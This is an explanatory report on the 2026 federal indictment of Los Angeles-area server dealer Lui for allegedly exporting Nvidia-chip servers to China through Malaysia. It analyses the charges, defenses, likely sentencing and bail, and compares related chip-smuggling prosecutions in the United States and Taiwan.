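Officials described the buyer in different ways on the day of the arrest. Rozhavsky of the FBI alleged sales of hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of technology to the Chinese government. Bill Essayli, the senior federal prosecutor in Los Angeles, said only that the servers went "to China". Accounts of the indictment refer to a "China-based buyer" for the 27 servers, and The Business Times calls the recipients "buyers in China".

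These descriptions could all be true, since a company based in China can be state-owned, and a private company can buy equipment for a ministry or the army. Rozhavsky may have been drawing on evidence that prosecutors did not need for the charges, or he may have been speaking loosely and treating any sale to a Chinese company as a sale to the state. In the release, the FBI attributed the claim to its investigation but did not identify an agency, a contract or a payment from public funds.

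The narrower wording is safer to rely on, because Rozhavsky's claim covers most of the alleged sales, while the published account of the transactions links only $7.6 million worth of servers to any Chinese buyer.

### The dates and the role of Singapore

Officials say the alleged conduct took place in 2023 and 2024, but every dated transaction in the reports by MyNewsLA, Kovar and IANS is from 2024. The exact dates and models of any 2023 shipments would matter more than those of the 2024 shipments, because the chip rules changed in autumn 2023.

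The indictment reportedly mentions the RTX 5090, a 2025 product. Either some of the alleged conduct continued after 2024, or the indictment mentions the card for another reason, such as to give examples of controlled products.

Prosecutors named both Singapore and Malaysia as transit countries, but the one shipment that these three reports trace went through Kuala Lumpur, and both of the paying companies were Malaysian. The reports also leave unclear how many servers went through Singapore, who received them there and whether the money for them came through the same two companies.

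### Lui's response

The reports of 1 and 2 October included no public response from Lui to these allegations. Kovar had asked both Lui and Earthmade for comment. When Kovar called the company, a recording asked callers to leave a message for someone, followed by a man's voice saying "Greg".

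## The charges and the court case so far

The grand jury charged Lui with three crimes, each covering a different part of the same alleged trade. The first concerns an agreement to get servers to China without licenses, the second the shipping of goods out of the United States, and the third the money. *San Gabriel Man Charged in $300M China Smuggling Case* gave the longest prison term for each:

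| Count | Law | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy to violate export-control law | 50 U.S.C. 4819 | 20 years |
| Smuggling goods out of the United States | 18 U.S.C. 554 | 10 years |
| Conspiracy to launder money | 18 U.S.C. 1956 | 20 years |

### Conspiracy to violate export-control law

The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) makes it a crime to willfully violate the EAR or conspire to do so. To convict Lui on this count, jurors would have to find that he agreed with at least one other person to get servers to China without the required licenses. They would also have to find that he knew the aim of the agreement, meant to help achieve it and acted willfully, which roughly means he knew the conduct was illegal.

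Prosecutors must show that the plan, if carried out, would have broken a specific rule. In a 2025 Texas case with a charge of the same name, the US Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* cited the EAR's general ban on unlicensed exports of controlled items, the section that sets the license requirement for advanced chips, and the list of controlled goods. In Lui's case, prosecutors will probably need evidence of which chips the servers contained and when the servers left, because the chip limits changed during the period the indictment covers. BIS officials often testify about licensing in export trials.

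The crime in the conspiracy count is the agreement itself, so prosecutors do not have to prove that any server reached China. They also do not have to prove that shipping the servers from Los Angeles was illegal, if the conspirators had agreed to reexport them from Malaysia without a license. The count is therefore broader than the smuggling charge. Its maximum penalty is also higher than the five years allowed under the general federal conspiracy law.

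The alleged false end-user documents, January 2024 order for 27 servers and email about a China-based buyer all bear on this count. Jurors could convict on that order alone. That verdict would not settle whether the trade was worth $300 million, and prosecutors would have to support that figure at sentencing, where a judge usually needs to find only that a fact is more likely than not to be true.

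### Smuggling goods out of the United States

The smuggling law applies to anyone who fraudulently or knowingly exports goods contrary to any US law or regulation. It also applies to people who buy, sell or help move goods before they leave the country, knowing they are intended for illegal export. Lui allegedly ordered the 27 servers and helped arrange their shipment, so prosecutors could argue that he broke the law in both ways. The published accounts do not connect this count to a particular shipment, although it most likely concerns the 27 servers.

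The law covers goods leaving the United States, so the smuggling count depends on whether the servers were already bound for China when they left Los Angeles. If someone in Malaysia decided to divert them later, the count would be much weaker, even if the reexport violated the EAR.

A false export declaration could give prosecutors another basis for a conviction. Federal law prohibits knowingly filing false export information, and such a filing can make a shipment contrary to law, as can the lack of a required license. Lying on a manufacturer's end-user form is different because the form goes to a private company and is not a customs filing, but it could still be evidence of fraud or of what the buyer knew.

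### Conspiracy to launder money

Federal money laundering law covers more than hiding the origin of criminal profits. One provision prohibits sending money into or out of the United States with the intent to promote certain crimes, including smuggling goods out of the country, even if the money comes from a lawful source. Another covers transactions that use the proceeds of a crime to promote more of it or to disguise where the proceeds came from.

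The main allegation here is that two Malaysian companies paid Earthmade $176 million. If the companies were paying for servers that everyone involved knew were going to China, prosecutors could argue that the transfers promoted smuggling, because Earthmade needed money to buy the machines. They could also point to any proceeds from one shipment that Earthmade spent on the next. News reports do not specify which theory the government is using.

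Prosecutors would have to prove more under a theory of concealment. In *Cuellar v. United States* (2008), police found about $81,000 hidden under the floor of a car heading for Mexico. The Supreme Court reversed the driver's money laundering conviction because prosecutors had shown that he hid the money during the trip, but not that the purpose of the trip was to disguise the money's source or ownership. An openly recorded bank transfer from a trading company to its supplier would be weak evidence of concealment unless the company was a front for someone else.

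Prosecutors would have to prove that Lui agreed to conduct such transactions and knew their unlawful purpose. They would not have to prove that anyone acted on the agreement, as the Supreme Court held in *Whitfield v. United States* (2005). But the count depends on the alleged export crime. If jurors concluded that Lui thought he was selling servers to Malaysian data centers, the payments would be ordinary revenue.

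This count also carries the greatest financial risk, with a maximum fine of $500,000 or twice the value of the property involved, whichever is greater. If a jury found that the full $176 million was involved in the laundering, the maximum would be about $352 million, compared with $1 million for an ECRA violation. The government could also seek forfeiture of that property.

### Willfulness and knowledge

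A trial would probably center on what Lui knew, because much of the other evidence is likely to be in purchase orders, bank records and freight documents. To prove willful unlicensed exports, the government needs to show that he knew both that the servers were going to China and that the conduct was unlawful. He could have known the destination without knowing that the exports were illegal, or known the license rules but believed that the servers would stay in Malaysia.

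The leading case on willfulness is *Bryan v. United States* (1998), in which a man had resold pistols on Brooklyn street corners without a federal dealer's license. Prosecutors had no evidence that he knew of the license requirement, but the Supreme Court upheld his conviction because they had shown that he knew he was breaking the law. He had used other people to buy the guns and had promised to file off the serial numbers. Courts have applied similar reasoning to export crimes, so prosecutors in a chip case do not have to show that the defendant had read the EAR or could calculate a chip's total processing performance.

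The Los Angeles dealer in the earlier example did not act willfully if the Malaysian customer sent the server on to Hong Kong without the dealer's knowledge. If the dealer knew the server was going to Hong Kong and still named the Malaysian data center on the form, the false entry would suggest that the dealer also knew disclosing the real destination would stop the sale.

A dealer might also suspect the truth and avoid learning it. For example, the supposed data center might have no website and list an apartment as its address, and the dealer might tell an employee not to call. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that something is true, and it can be inferred when a person deliberately avoids the facts. Criminal courts apply a similar but demanding test. The defendant must have believed there was a high probability that the fact was true and taken deliberate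 steps to avoid confirming it, so carelessness is not enough. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving willfulness, so a dealer whom a jury would acquit could still face a large fine.

The allegedly false documents are probably the government's best evidence on this point in the published accounts, if Lui knew they were false. A person who thinks a sale is lawful has less reason to invent an end user. But a buyer may also deceive a supplier for commercial reasons, since a manufacturer's contract may prohibit resale outside a territory even where the law allows it. Prosecutors would want to show that the lie was meant to avoid the license requirement.

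If Lui read the warning on the packing list for the 27 servers, it could help show that he knew of the requirement, but not that he knew the destination. The March 2024 email concerns the destination, but a co-conspirator wrote it after the servers had left the United States, so it does not prove what Lui knew in January.

Messages between the participants before the shipment would be stronger evidence. In a 2025 case that the same Los Angeles prosecutors brought against two people, the US Department of Justice (2025) cited communications about shipping chips to China through Malaysia to evade US export laws. Such a message would be evidence of both the destination and the illegality, but the published accounts of Lui's indictment do not quote one from him.

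### Defenses in a case of this kind

Lui has not publicly raised any of the defenses that follow. They are available to defendants in export cases generally, and some would be hard to combine. For example, a lawyer who told jurors that the servers stayed in Malaysia would have trouble also persuading them that the client sent the servers to China honestly believing that no license was needed.

A reseller's most direct defense is good faith, meaning that a customer supplied the end-user statement and the reseller believed it. Emails asking the customer for proof of installation would support this, as would having refused other suspicious orders. Evidence that the reseller wrote the statement or coached the customer on its contents would undermine the defense.

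A defendant may admit knowing the destination but say the sale seemed lawful. Ignorance of the law is not normally a defense, but it can be one when the crime requires willfulness. The chip rules make this argument somewhat plausible for particular products and dates. A dealer could have misread the data sheet for an RTX 4090, or sold H800 servers to China in the summer of 2023, when those sales did not need a license. The argument is harder to believe from someone who had a packing list with an express warning about China.

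Defense lawyers could also dispute that there was a conspiracy. Prosecutors must show that the seller joined the unlawful plan, not merely that the buyer later committed a crime with the goods. Repeated orders, unusual payments and a share of the resale profits can all be evidence of this, though a large order alone could also be legitimate business for a successful reseller.

The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court whose decisions bind federal judges in Los Angeles, has rejected the argument that the export regulations are too complicated for a criminal conviction to be fair. In *United States v. Guo* (2011), which involved thermal-imaging cameras destined for China, the court acknowledged that the rules were complex but found that a person could work out what they required, and that the need to prove intent protected people who made innocent mistakes.

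A defense lawyer can also challenge the evidence by asking the judge to exclude statements by people who will not testify, questioning whether foreign freight records are authentic, or contesting a search. Arguing that the charges came too late is unlikely to work for conduct in 2023 and 2024, because prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges of this kind and the grand jury returned the indictment within that period.

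### Why reports differ between 20 and 50 years

News reports differ on the maximum sentence Lui could receive. *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* (Uko, 2026) gives 20 years, the highest maximum for any one count. *涉將受控晶片轉運中國 加州華裔男子被捕面臨50年監禁* (Wang, 2026) gives 50 years, the sum of the maximums for all three counts.

The charges carry a combined statutory maximum of 50 years. Lui could receive that sentence only if a judge imposed the longest term on every count and ordered him to serve the terms one after another. Federal judges more often let sentences for related counts run at the same time. The figure of 20 years is too low as a legal limit, but it is not necessarily a good prediction of his sentence. Congress sets maximum sentences high enough to cover the worst version of a crime, and none of these counts has a mandatory minimum.

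### A sentencing example

Federal judges begin sentencing with the Sentencing Guidelines, a manual that converts the facts of a crime and the defendant's record into a recommended range. They start with an offense level for the crime, add or subtract points, and then use a table to find the range in months. Under *United States v. Booker* (2005), judges must consider the range but may impose a different sentence.

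Section 2M5.1 of the federal sentencing guidelines covers evasion of export controls. It sets an offense level of 26 if the defendant evaded "national security controls" and 14 in most other cases. The money-laundering guideline generally takes the level of the underlying crime and adds 2 for a conviction under section 1956. Because the three counts concern the same conduct, a judge would usually group them and use the highest resulting level instead of adding separate sentences.

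The examples below use the 2025 manual and assume convictions on all three counts and no criminal record. They subtract 2 points for a first offender with no leadership role, and another 3 for an early guilty plea.

| Further assumptions | Calculation | Recommended range |
|---|---|---|
| National security controls apply; conviction at trial | 26 + 2 − 2 = 26 | 63 to 78 months |
| The same, but with an early guilty plea | 26 + 2 − 3 − 2 = 23 | 46 to 57 months |
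| National security controls apply; conviction at trial; the defendant directed someone else in the laundering | 26 + 2 + 2 = 30 | 97 to 121 months |
| National security controls do not apply; conviction at trial | 14 + 2 − 2 = 14 | 15 to 21 months |

The first range is roughly five to six and a half years. These examples illustrate the method, and a judge might find other facts that raise or lower the level. The Sentencing Commission usually amends the manual each November. Judges use the edition in force on the day of sentencing unless it would produce a harsher range than the one in force when the defendant committed the crime.

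The choice between levels 26 and 14 makes the largest difference, and lawyers could reasonably argue about it. BIS lists "regional stability" as a reason for controlling these chips, and in the Texas complaint the US Department of Justice cited the regional stability section of the EAR for the license requirement. The EAR have a separate section for "national security" controls, so a defense lawyer could argue for the lower level. Prosecutors would answer that a control's purpose matters more than its label, and BIS explained in 2022 that it was restricting the chips because of their military uses. Courts have accepted similar reasoning about trade embargoes, so the higher level seems more likely.

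The value of the goods does not change the offense level under section 2M5.1. A defendant who illegally exported $7.6 million worth of servers starts at the same level as one who exported $300 million worth. But under the manual's commentary, judges should consider the volume of trade, the threat to US security, the amount of planning and whether there were several violations. For those reasons, a judge who accepted the government's account of the Lui case might choose the top of the range or go above it.

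### From the indictment to the first hearing

The grand jury returned the indictment on 29 September 2026, and the court unsealed it after agents arrested Lui on 1 October. The Department of Justice expected his first appearance and arraignment that afternoon, but MyNewsLA, citing the US Attorney's Office, and IANS both gave the date as Friday, 2 October. All three accounts predate the hearing, so they do not establish which day it took place.

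At a first appearance, a magistrate judge tells the defendant about the charges and the right to a lawyer, and considers whether to release the defendant before trial. At an arraignment, the defendant enters a plea, which is commonly not guilty, even for defendants who later reach an agreement with prosecutors, because they have seen little of the evidence.

Prosecutors asked the court to hold Lui without bail because of a "serious risk" that he would flee, according to Сизов, whose article draws on Bloomberg's coverage. The phrase comes from the federal bail law, which entitles the government to a detention hearing when it claims such a risk. The judge must then decide whether any conditions, such as posting a bond, surrendering a passport or electronic monitoring, would reasonably ensure that the defendant returns to court. In the Ninth Circuit, prosecutors who argue flight risk need to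 show only that, more likely than not, no conditions would be enough.

The law does not presume that people accused of these export and laundering crimes should stay in jail before trial. Judges consider the charges, the evidence, and the defendant's finances, family and ties to the area. Prosecutors could point to a possible long sentence and to business contacts abroad, and Lui's lawyers could point to his home and company in the Los Angeles area. Reuters' *Two Chinese nationals charged for illegal Nvidia AI chip exports to China* covered the 2025 chip case in the same court. It reported that one defendant, a permanent resident, was released on a $250,000 bond, while the other, who had overstayed her visa, was waiting for a detention hearing.

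By early December 2026, news outlets had not reported whether the judge granted Lui bail, how he pleaded, which judge would preside at trial or when the trial would start. They had not reported any new charges either. The court's docket, the official list of filings and rulings, may still record some of these steps.

Federal law generally requires a trial to begin within 70 days of the unsealing of the indictment or the defendant's first appearance, whichever is later. If Lui appeared on 1 or 2 October, the 70 days would end on 10 or 11 December. But judges exclude time spent on many pretrial motions and can allow more time for a complex case, so trials often start much later. Wally Liaw, the Supermicro co-founder charged in March 2026, is due in court on 3 May 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

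Prosecutors could ask a grand jury in the intervening months for a superseding indictment, which replaces the original and can add charges or defendants. The unidentified co-conspirators make that a real possibility. If one of them agreed to testify, prosecutors could ask directly what Lui knew about where the servers were going.

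## Other chip smuggling prosecutions in 2025 and 2026

Between August 2025 and August 2026, prosecutors in Los Angeles, Tampa, Houston, New York and the Taiwanese port of Keelung announced charges over Nvidia chips allegedly bound for China. Two men and one company pleaded guilty. The other charges described below are allegations, like those against Lui.

### The Los Angeles arrests of August 2025

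The office that charged Lui had brought a smaller case a year earlier. In early August 2025, agents arrested Shiwei Yang, and Chuan Geng surrendered the same day. Both were 28-year-old Chinese nationals whose company, ALX Solutions, was in El Monte, another suburb east of Los Angeles. According to the Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*, they allegedly used the company to send tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips to China without licenses between October 2022 and July 2025. The department did not name the chip but quoted a description of it as the most powerful GPU on the market, which fits the H100. ALX was founded shortly after the United States began requiring licenses for such chips.

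Export records showed that a December 2024 shipment and at least 20 earlier ones went to shipping and freight-forwarding companies in Singapore and Malaysia. Freight forwarders arrange transport for other businesses and have little use for AI chips themselves. Prosecutors also allege that ALX mislabeled the GPUs in the December shipment.

The payments may be the most damaging evidence. ALX received its money from companies in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from a Chinese company in January 2024, and nothing from the companies that supposedly received the goods. In Lui's case, the reported payments came from Malaysia, where the servers were supposed to go.

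Geng and Yang each face a charge of violating ECRA, the same law cited in Lui's first count. The court scheduled their arraignment for September 2025, and the department's announcement does not cover later events.

### The Tampa property company

In November 2025 agents arrested four men in Florida, Alabama and California over GPUs sent through Malaysia and Thailand. The nominal buyer was Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that two of the men, Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li, owned and controlled. It had never taken part in a property deal, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). In FOX 13 News' *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China*, the local US attorney, Gregory Kehoe, called the company "a complete front" and asked why a realty company would be sending GPUs to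 Southeast Asia.

Another defendant, Brian Raymond, allegedly supplied the chips through his electronics company in Alabama. Fortune reported that the indictment describes him as the sole owner of a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia GPUs. If that is right, Janford's odd name mattered less, because the first seller was allegedly part of the scheme and did not need to be fooled. The fourth man, Jing Chen, was in the United States on a student visa.

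The indictment covers four exports. The first two allegedly sent 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Agents stopped the other two, which involved ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s and 50 separate H200s. The government is seeking forfeiture of the 50 H200s. It also alleges that the men made up contracts, lied about where the chips were going and received more than $3.89 million in wire transfers from China.

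That trade is much smaller than the one Lui is accused of, but it led to many more charges. Ho faces 18 counts and Raymond 12, because prosecutors charged individual exports and wire transfers as well as the conspiracies behind them. Li and Chen face four each. Lui faces three, two of them for conspiracy. Charging each shipment separately gives jurors more ways to convict, but prosecutors must then prove the details of each one. The public record doesn't show whether they still lack that evidence for most of Lui's alleged trade or simply preferred a shorter trial.

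### Operation Gatekeeper in Houston

Federal prosecutors in Houston announced their case, Operation Gatekeeper, on 8 December 2025. It is the best documented of the group because Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, had already pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports on 10 October 2025. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. More than $50 million of the funding came from China.

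The Wire China, drawing on Hsu's plea agreement, reported that $160 million was roughly what he initially agreed to pay the computer maker Lenovo for more than 7,000 GPUs. Investigators intercepted some of the chips that he and others later tried to move.

Hao Global made its first purchase in October 2024, buying 60 baseboards, the circuit boards that connect up to eight GPUs, for $10.8 million. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance staff that the chips were for an American end user, although the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. A courier collected the boards in North Carolina and flew them from New York to Singapore and then to Hong Kong. The boards cost $180,000 each. The servers in Lui's January 2024 order cost an average of $281,000, so a board at that price would leave about $100,000 for the processors, case and other parts.

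The second, larger order was for 300 baseboards with 2,400 GPUs, at a price of $55.6 million. A Hong Kong logistics company called Fortune Global wired Hao Global $1.5 million in January 2025, and two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same sum as a deposit. This time he named an AI company in Thailand as the end user. BIS agents detained the goods in Atlanta that February. CyberScoop reported that the shipping information was wrong.

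After that, the group allegedly changed its method. Trucks took chips to warehouses around New York, where workers covered Nvidia's name with labels for a nonexistent brand, "SANDKYAN". Fanyue Gong, a former IBM engineer whose company provided IT services to supermarkets and karaoke businesses, allegedly directed the workers through a group chat with 20 to 30 members. The Wire China counted five such shipments. They went to Canada with paperwork describing the goods as "adapters", and probably continued to China. Some of the pallets came from a vendor in Massachusetts rather than from Hsu, so the warehouses apparently served more than one supplier. The US Department of Justice's complaint against Gong alleges that the offenses began in November 2023, almost a year before Hsu's first purchase from Lenovo.

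In May 2025, after a tip, BIS sent an undercover agent to a New Jersey warehouse and secretly removed the GPUs. The group seems to have believed thieves had taken them. A person linked to Fortune Global offered the undercover agent $1 million for their return but wanted to inspect them first. Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Beijing data-center company, allegedly organized the inspection team. Agents watched on surveillance cameras as the team compared the relabeled boxes with photographs of the originals. An associate then wired the ransom to an account the government controlled. BIS detained the GPUs when three trucks arrived to collect them.

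Prosecutors have unusually direct evidence for an export case: the chips, the false labels, video of the inspection and a payment that makes little sense for "adapters". They also accuse Yuan of agreeing to tell the inspectors not to mention China.

Lenovo, which faces no charges, told The Wire China that Hsu had falsified his identity, paperwork and compliance assurances. Gong is charged with conspiring to smuggle goods, and Yuan with conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act. Both have pleaded not guilty.

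### The dispute over White House records

On the day he announced the Houston case, US Attorney Nicholas Ganjei compared the difference between the seized chips and the weaker models approved for export to that between shooting a bullet and throwing one, according to Covering Katy News. Within hours, President Trump announced that he would allow sales to China of the H200, one of the two models in the case.

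Gong and Yuan were due to stand trial on 15 June 2026. Lawyers for one of them argued that the administration's discussions with Nvidia and China might help prove their client's innocence. In early June, Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered prosecutors to hand over nonpublic presidential materials about the policy change, reasoning that the president and the Justice Department both belong to the executive branch, which prosecutes. Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026) reported that he had earlier indicated that failing to produce the records would warrant dismissing the case. The department replied that the communications were privileged.

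On 15 June, Hoyt withdrew his demand for the White House records. In one paragraph of an order, he accepted that prosecutors had met their obligations without them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). The order also postponed the trial without setting a new date.

His original order concerned discovery, the duty to give the defense material that might help it, and would not have kept any of the government's evidence from the jury even if it had stood. The politics will still be awkward for prosecutors at trial. Liz Cannon, who once supervised export cases at the department, suggested calling a Commerce Department licensing officer to testify that the president's remarks had not changed the policy in force when the chips moved.

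Lui's lawyers could ask for the same records, but they would have a harder time explaining why the records are relevant. The last payments reported in his case came in October 2024, more than a year before Trump's announcement, and the H200 was not among the chips reportedly named in his indictment.

### The Supermicro co-founder and the $2.5 billion

The largest case became public in New York in March 2026. It involves servers from Supermicro, although the Department of Justice calls the company only "the U.S. Manufacturer" and has not charged it. The defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder who was also a board member and senior vice president; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors describe as a "fixer".

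Liaw and Chang allegedly told executives of a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers in its own name. Many of the machines were assembled in the United States. They went first to Supermicro's facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1, which allegedly had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. The defendants and Company-1 also allegedly wrote false records naming Company-1 as the end user, so that Supermicro's compliance staff would approve the sales. Unlike Lui, who allegedly deceived manufacturers as an outside customer, Liaw and Chang are accused of deceiving their own employer.

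Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from Supermicro between 2024 and 2025. In the department's summary, prosecutors do not allege that all of them reached China. They give a figure for only one period, alleging that at least $510 million worth of American-assembled servers went there between late April and mid-May 2025. News accounts often conflate the two sums. For example, a summary of the Reuters report on Sun's plea, which AsiaOne carried as *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), describes a conspiracy to divert the full $2.5 billion.

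The $510 million covers only about three weeks of a scheme that allegedly lasted much longer, so the value of everything diverted would be somewhere between the two figures. Even the lower figure is more than what prosecutors say Lui smuggled over two years. The hurry may have been related to the AI Diffusion Rule, which companies were due to start following on 15 May 2025, but the department's summary does not make that connection.

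The restriction to servers assembled in the United States probably has a legal purpose, because all three men are charged with conspiring to smuggle goods out of the country.

### The dummy servers

If the servers were in China, Company-1 would have had trouble showing them to Supermicro or the US government for an inspection. Prosecutors allege that the defendants filled storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas of Supermicro servers.

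Supermicro's compliance team visited in August 2025 and recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes, but the real machines had allegedly left for China by then. The Commerce Department planned its own inspection for December 19. The day before, surveillance cameras allegedly recorded Sun and another broker unpacking dummy servers in a rented warehouse, using a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers, attaching them to the dummies and their boxes, and repacking everything. At the inspection, Sun allegedly answered questions while pretending to be an assistant from the buyer's law firm.

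The trick would work because an inspector typically counts the machines and compares their serial numbers with a list from the manufacturer. Replicas labeled with the right serial numbers can pass both checks. Switching on a few servers, or opening the cases to look for GPUs, would have exposed the replicas.

The dummy servers also give prosecutors evidence of intent. A seller who named the wrong end user might have trusted a dishonest customer, but it is hard to think of an innocent reason to put a real server's serial number on a replica the day before a government inspection. The published allegations against Lui include nothing comparable.

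The officials' descriptions of the scale are hard to reconcile. James Barnacle of the FBI spoke of "hundreds of servers" diverted, while the department described thousands of dummies. Barnacle may have meant only the $510 million period. If so, and if there were fewer than 1,000 servers, they would have cost more than $510,000 each on average.

### Willy Sun's guilty plea

Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on Thursday, 8 October 2026, a week after Lui's arrest. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) lists four counts: conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods from the United States, to defraud the country and to obstruct justice. The first three match the March charges. The obstruction count is new and may relate to the December inspection.

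EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to 12 November, but news outlets had already reported the plea on 9 and 10 October, so Sun must have entered it by then. The November date could refer to a later version of the agreement or to its filing.

The agreement requires Sun to give prosecutors information and testimony if they ask. He is under home detention in New York, with two Taiwanese bank accounts frozen. He is due to be sentenced on 8 September 2027, four months after Liaw's next court date in May. This timing helps the government because a witness awaiting sentencing has a strong reason to cooperate, as defense lawyers usually point out to jurors.

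Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he denies the charges. Sun's plea does not prove Liaw's guilt, but if Sun testifies, he could describe conversations that would otherwise survive only as encrypted messages. Chang remains at large in Taiwan.

### The nine defendants in Taiwan

Taiwanese prosecutors in Keelung brought another case involving Supermicro servers on 24 August 2026. They charged nine people, including one from Nvidia and two who had worked for Supermicro, in connection with 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chip. The B300 is newer than the H200 and too powerful to be sold to China under the US policy that allows H200 sales. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) gives eight defendants in its headline, but other reports give nine.

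AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that 74 servers reached China, 50 through Indonesia, 16 directly, and eight through Japan and then Hong Kong. The other 56 never left Taiwan. Some of the defendants had set up a company in Japan to handle the eight servers sent through that country, and some allegedly built fake websites and falsified information to get around the export restrictions.

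According to the prosecutors' document, Nvidia's sales procedures require staff to visit any customer buying more than eight high-end servers. The Japanese shipment contained eight. AP does not report that anyone chose that number to avoid a visit, and it could be a coincidence.

The prosecutors called an Nvidia manager surnamed Chang the "key figure" because he allegedly authorized the release of the GPUs. He is not the Steven Chang of the New York case, who worked for Supermicro. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report, spells his name Zhang and calls this the first known indictment of an Nvidia worker over alleged illegal exports. Nvidia responded to the charges by promising to work with the Taiwanese authorities. It is not a defendant in the American cases.

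The penalties are much lower than in the United States. Prosecutors want the maximum sentence of five years for four of the nine defendants, including Chang. In New York, Liaw could receive 20 years for the export conspiracy alone.

### Sentences and the excluded evidence

The published accounts do not yet report any prison terms from other chip smuggling cases that could help predict a sentence for Lui. Hsu faced up to ten years and was due to be sentenced in Houston on 18 February 2026, but the accounts do not report the result.

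EconoTimes wrote on 1 December 2026 that five US cases, with 14 defendants, had produced guilty pleas, "judgments" and one decision excluding key evidence. A federal criminal judgment normally records the conviction and the sentence, so a judge may already have sentenced at least one defendant. The article did not specify which defendants received judgments or what the terms were.

It also did not identify the evidence that a judge had excluded, or explain why. The reason affects whether the ruling could help other defendants. If agents had searched one person's phone unlawfully, the ruling would help hardly anyone else. A ruling that foreign freight records were unreliable, or that a conspirator's emails were hearsay, could help Lui, whose lawyers might object to the March 2024 email on similar grounds. Without the ruling, it is unclear whether it weakens the case against Lui. The ruling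 is separate from Judge Hoyt's order on the White House records.

### How the cases compare with Lui's

These cases usually involve a buyer who appears to be allowed to have the chips, a stop in Southeast Asia, and paperwork that hides the Chinese customer. But Janford Realtor was an unlikely buyer of supercomputers, Gong's relabeled chips left for Canada, and 16 of the Taiwanese servers allegedly went directly to China.

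Lui's case stands out partly because the goods themselves were barely disguised. The packing list for his 27 servers apparently described them correctly, whereas the Houston group allegedly called GPUs "adapters" and Company-1 allegedly used unmarked boxes.

The evidence against Lui also seems to differ from that in these cases. Agents in Tampa and Houston stopped shipments in transit, and cameras recorded the alleged work on the dummy servers. No published account of Lui's case mentions a seized server, an undercover agent or a recording. Most of the alleged trade was over by the end of 2024, nearly two years before his arrest, so investigators may have had to reconstruct it from invoices, bank transfers and emails.

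The dollar figures are a poor guide to which scheme was biggest because they measure different things. The $160 million in the Houston case includes chips that never arrived, the $2.5 billion in the New York case is a sales total, and the $300 million in Lui's case is allegedly the value of servers that were smuggled.

| Case | Goods and value | Route | Alleged concealment | Last reported status |
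|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, August 2025: Geng and Yang | GPUs worth tens of millions of dollars | Singapore and Malaysia | Freight companies as recipients; mislabeled GPUs | Charged |
| Tampa, November 2025: Ho, Raymond, Li and Chen | 400 A100s exported; ten H100 computers and 50 H200s stopped | Malaysia and Thailand | Property company as buyer; fake contracts | Indicted |
| Houston, December 2025: Hsu, Gong and Yuan | H100s and H200s worth $160 million, including attempts | Singapore and Hong Kong; later Canada | False end users; invented brand | Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty; Gong and Yuan pleaded not guilty, trial postponed |
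| New York, March 2026: Liaw, Chang and Sun | $2.5 billion in servers sold to intermediary; at least $510 million diverted | Taiwan and Southeast Asia | False end user; unmarked boxes; dummy servers | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw pleaded not guilty; Chang at large |
| Keelung, August 2026: nine people | 130 B300 servers, of which 74 reached China | Indonesia; Japan and Hong Kong; direct | Fake websites; company set up in Japan | Indicted |
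| Los Angeles, October 2026: Lui | Servers worth more than $300 million | Malaysia and Singapore | False end-user documents | Indicted; no plea reported |

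## How much computing power $300 million of servers provides

Servers in the 27-server order averaged about $281,000 each. At that price, $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers, or about 8,500 GPUs at eight per server.

Server prices varied between cases. In another case, 232 servers allegedly bound for China through Thailand cost about $61.8 million, or $266,000 each, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. At that price, $300 million would buy about 9,000 GPUs. Malaysian customs officers seized 30 servers holding $12 million worth of chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*. That is $400,000 per server, possibly because the chips were newer, and at that price $300 million would buy 6,000 GPUs.

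The total would also be about 6,000 GPUs if prosecutors valued the servers at what Chinese buyers paid. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, lists a Chinese broker's $120 million order for 2,400 H100s, or $50,000 per GPU.

These figures assume H100s or something similar, but the indictment reportedly mentions older and cheaper chips too. An A100 does about a third as much arithmetic as an H100. If the buyers spent half the money on A100 servers, and those servers were half the price of H100 servers, they would have received about 12,800 GPUs with the combined computing power of only 7,000 H100s.

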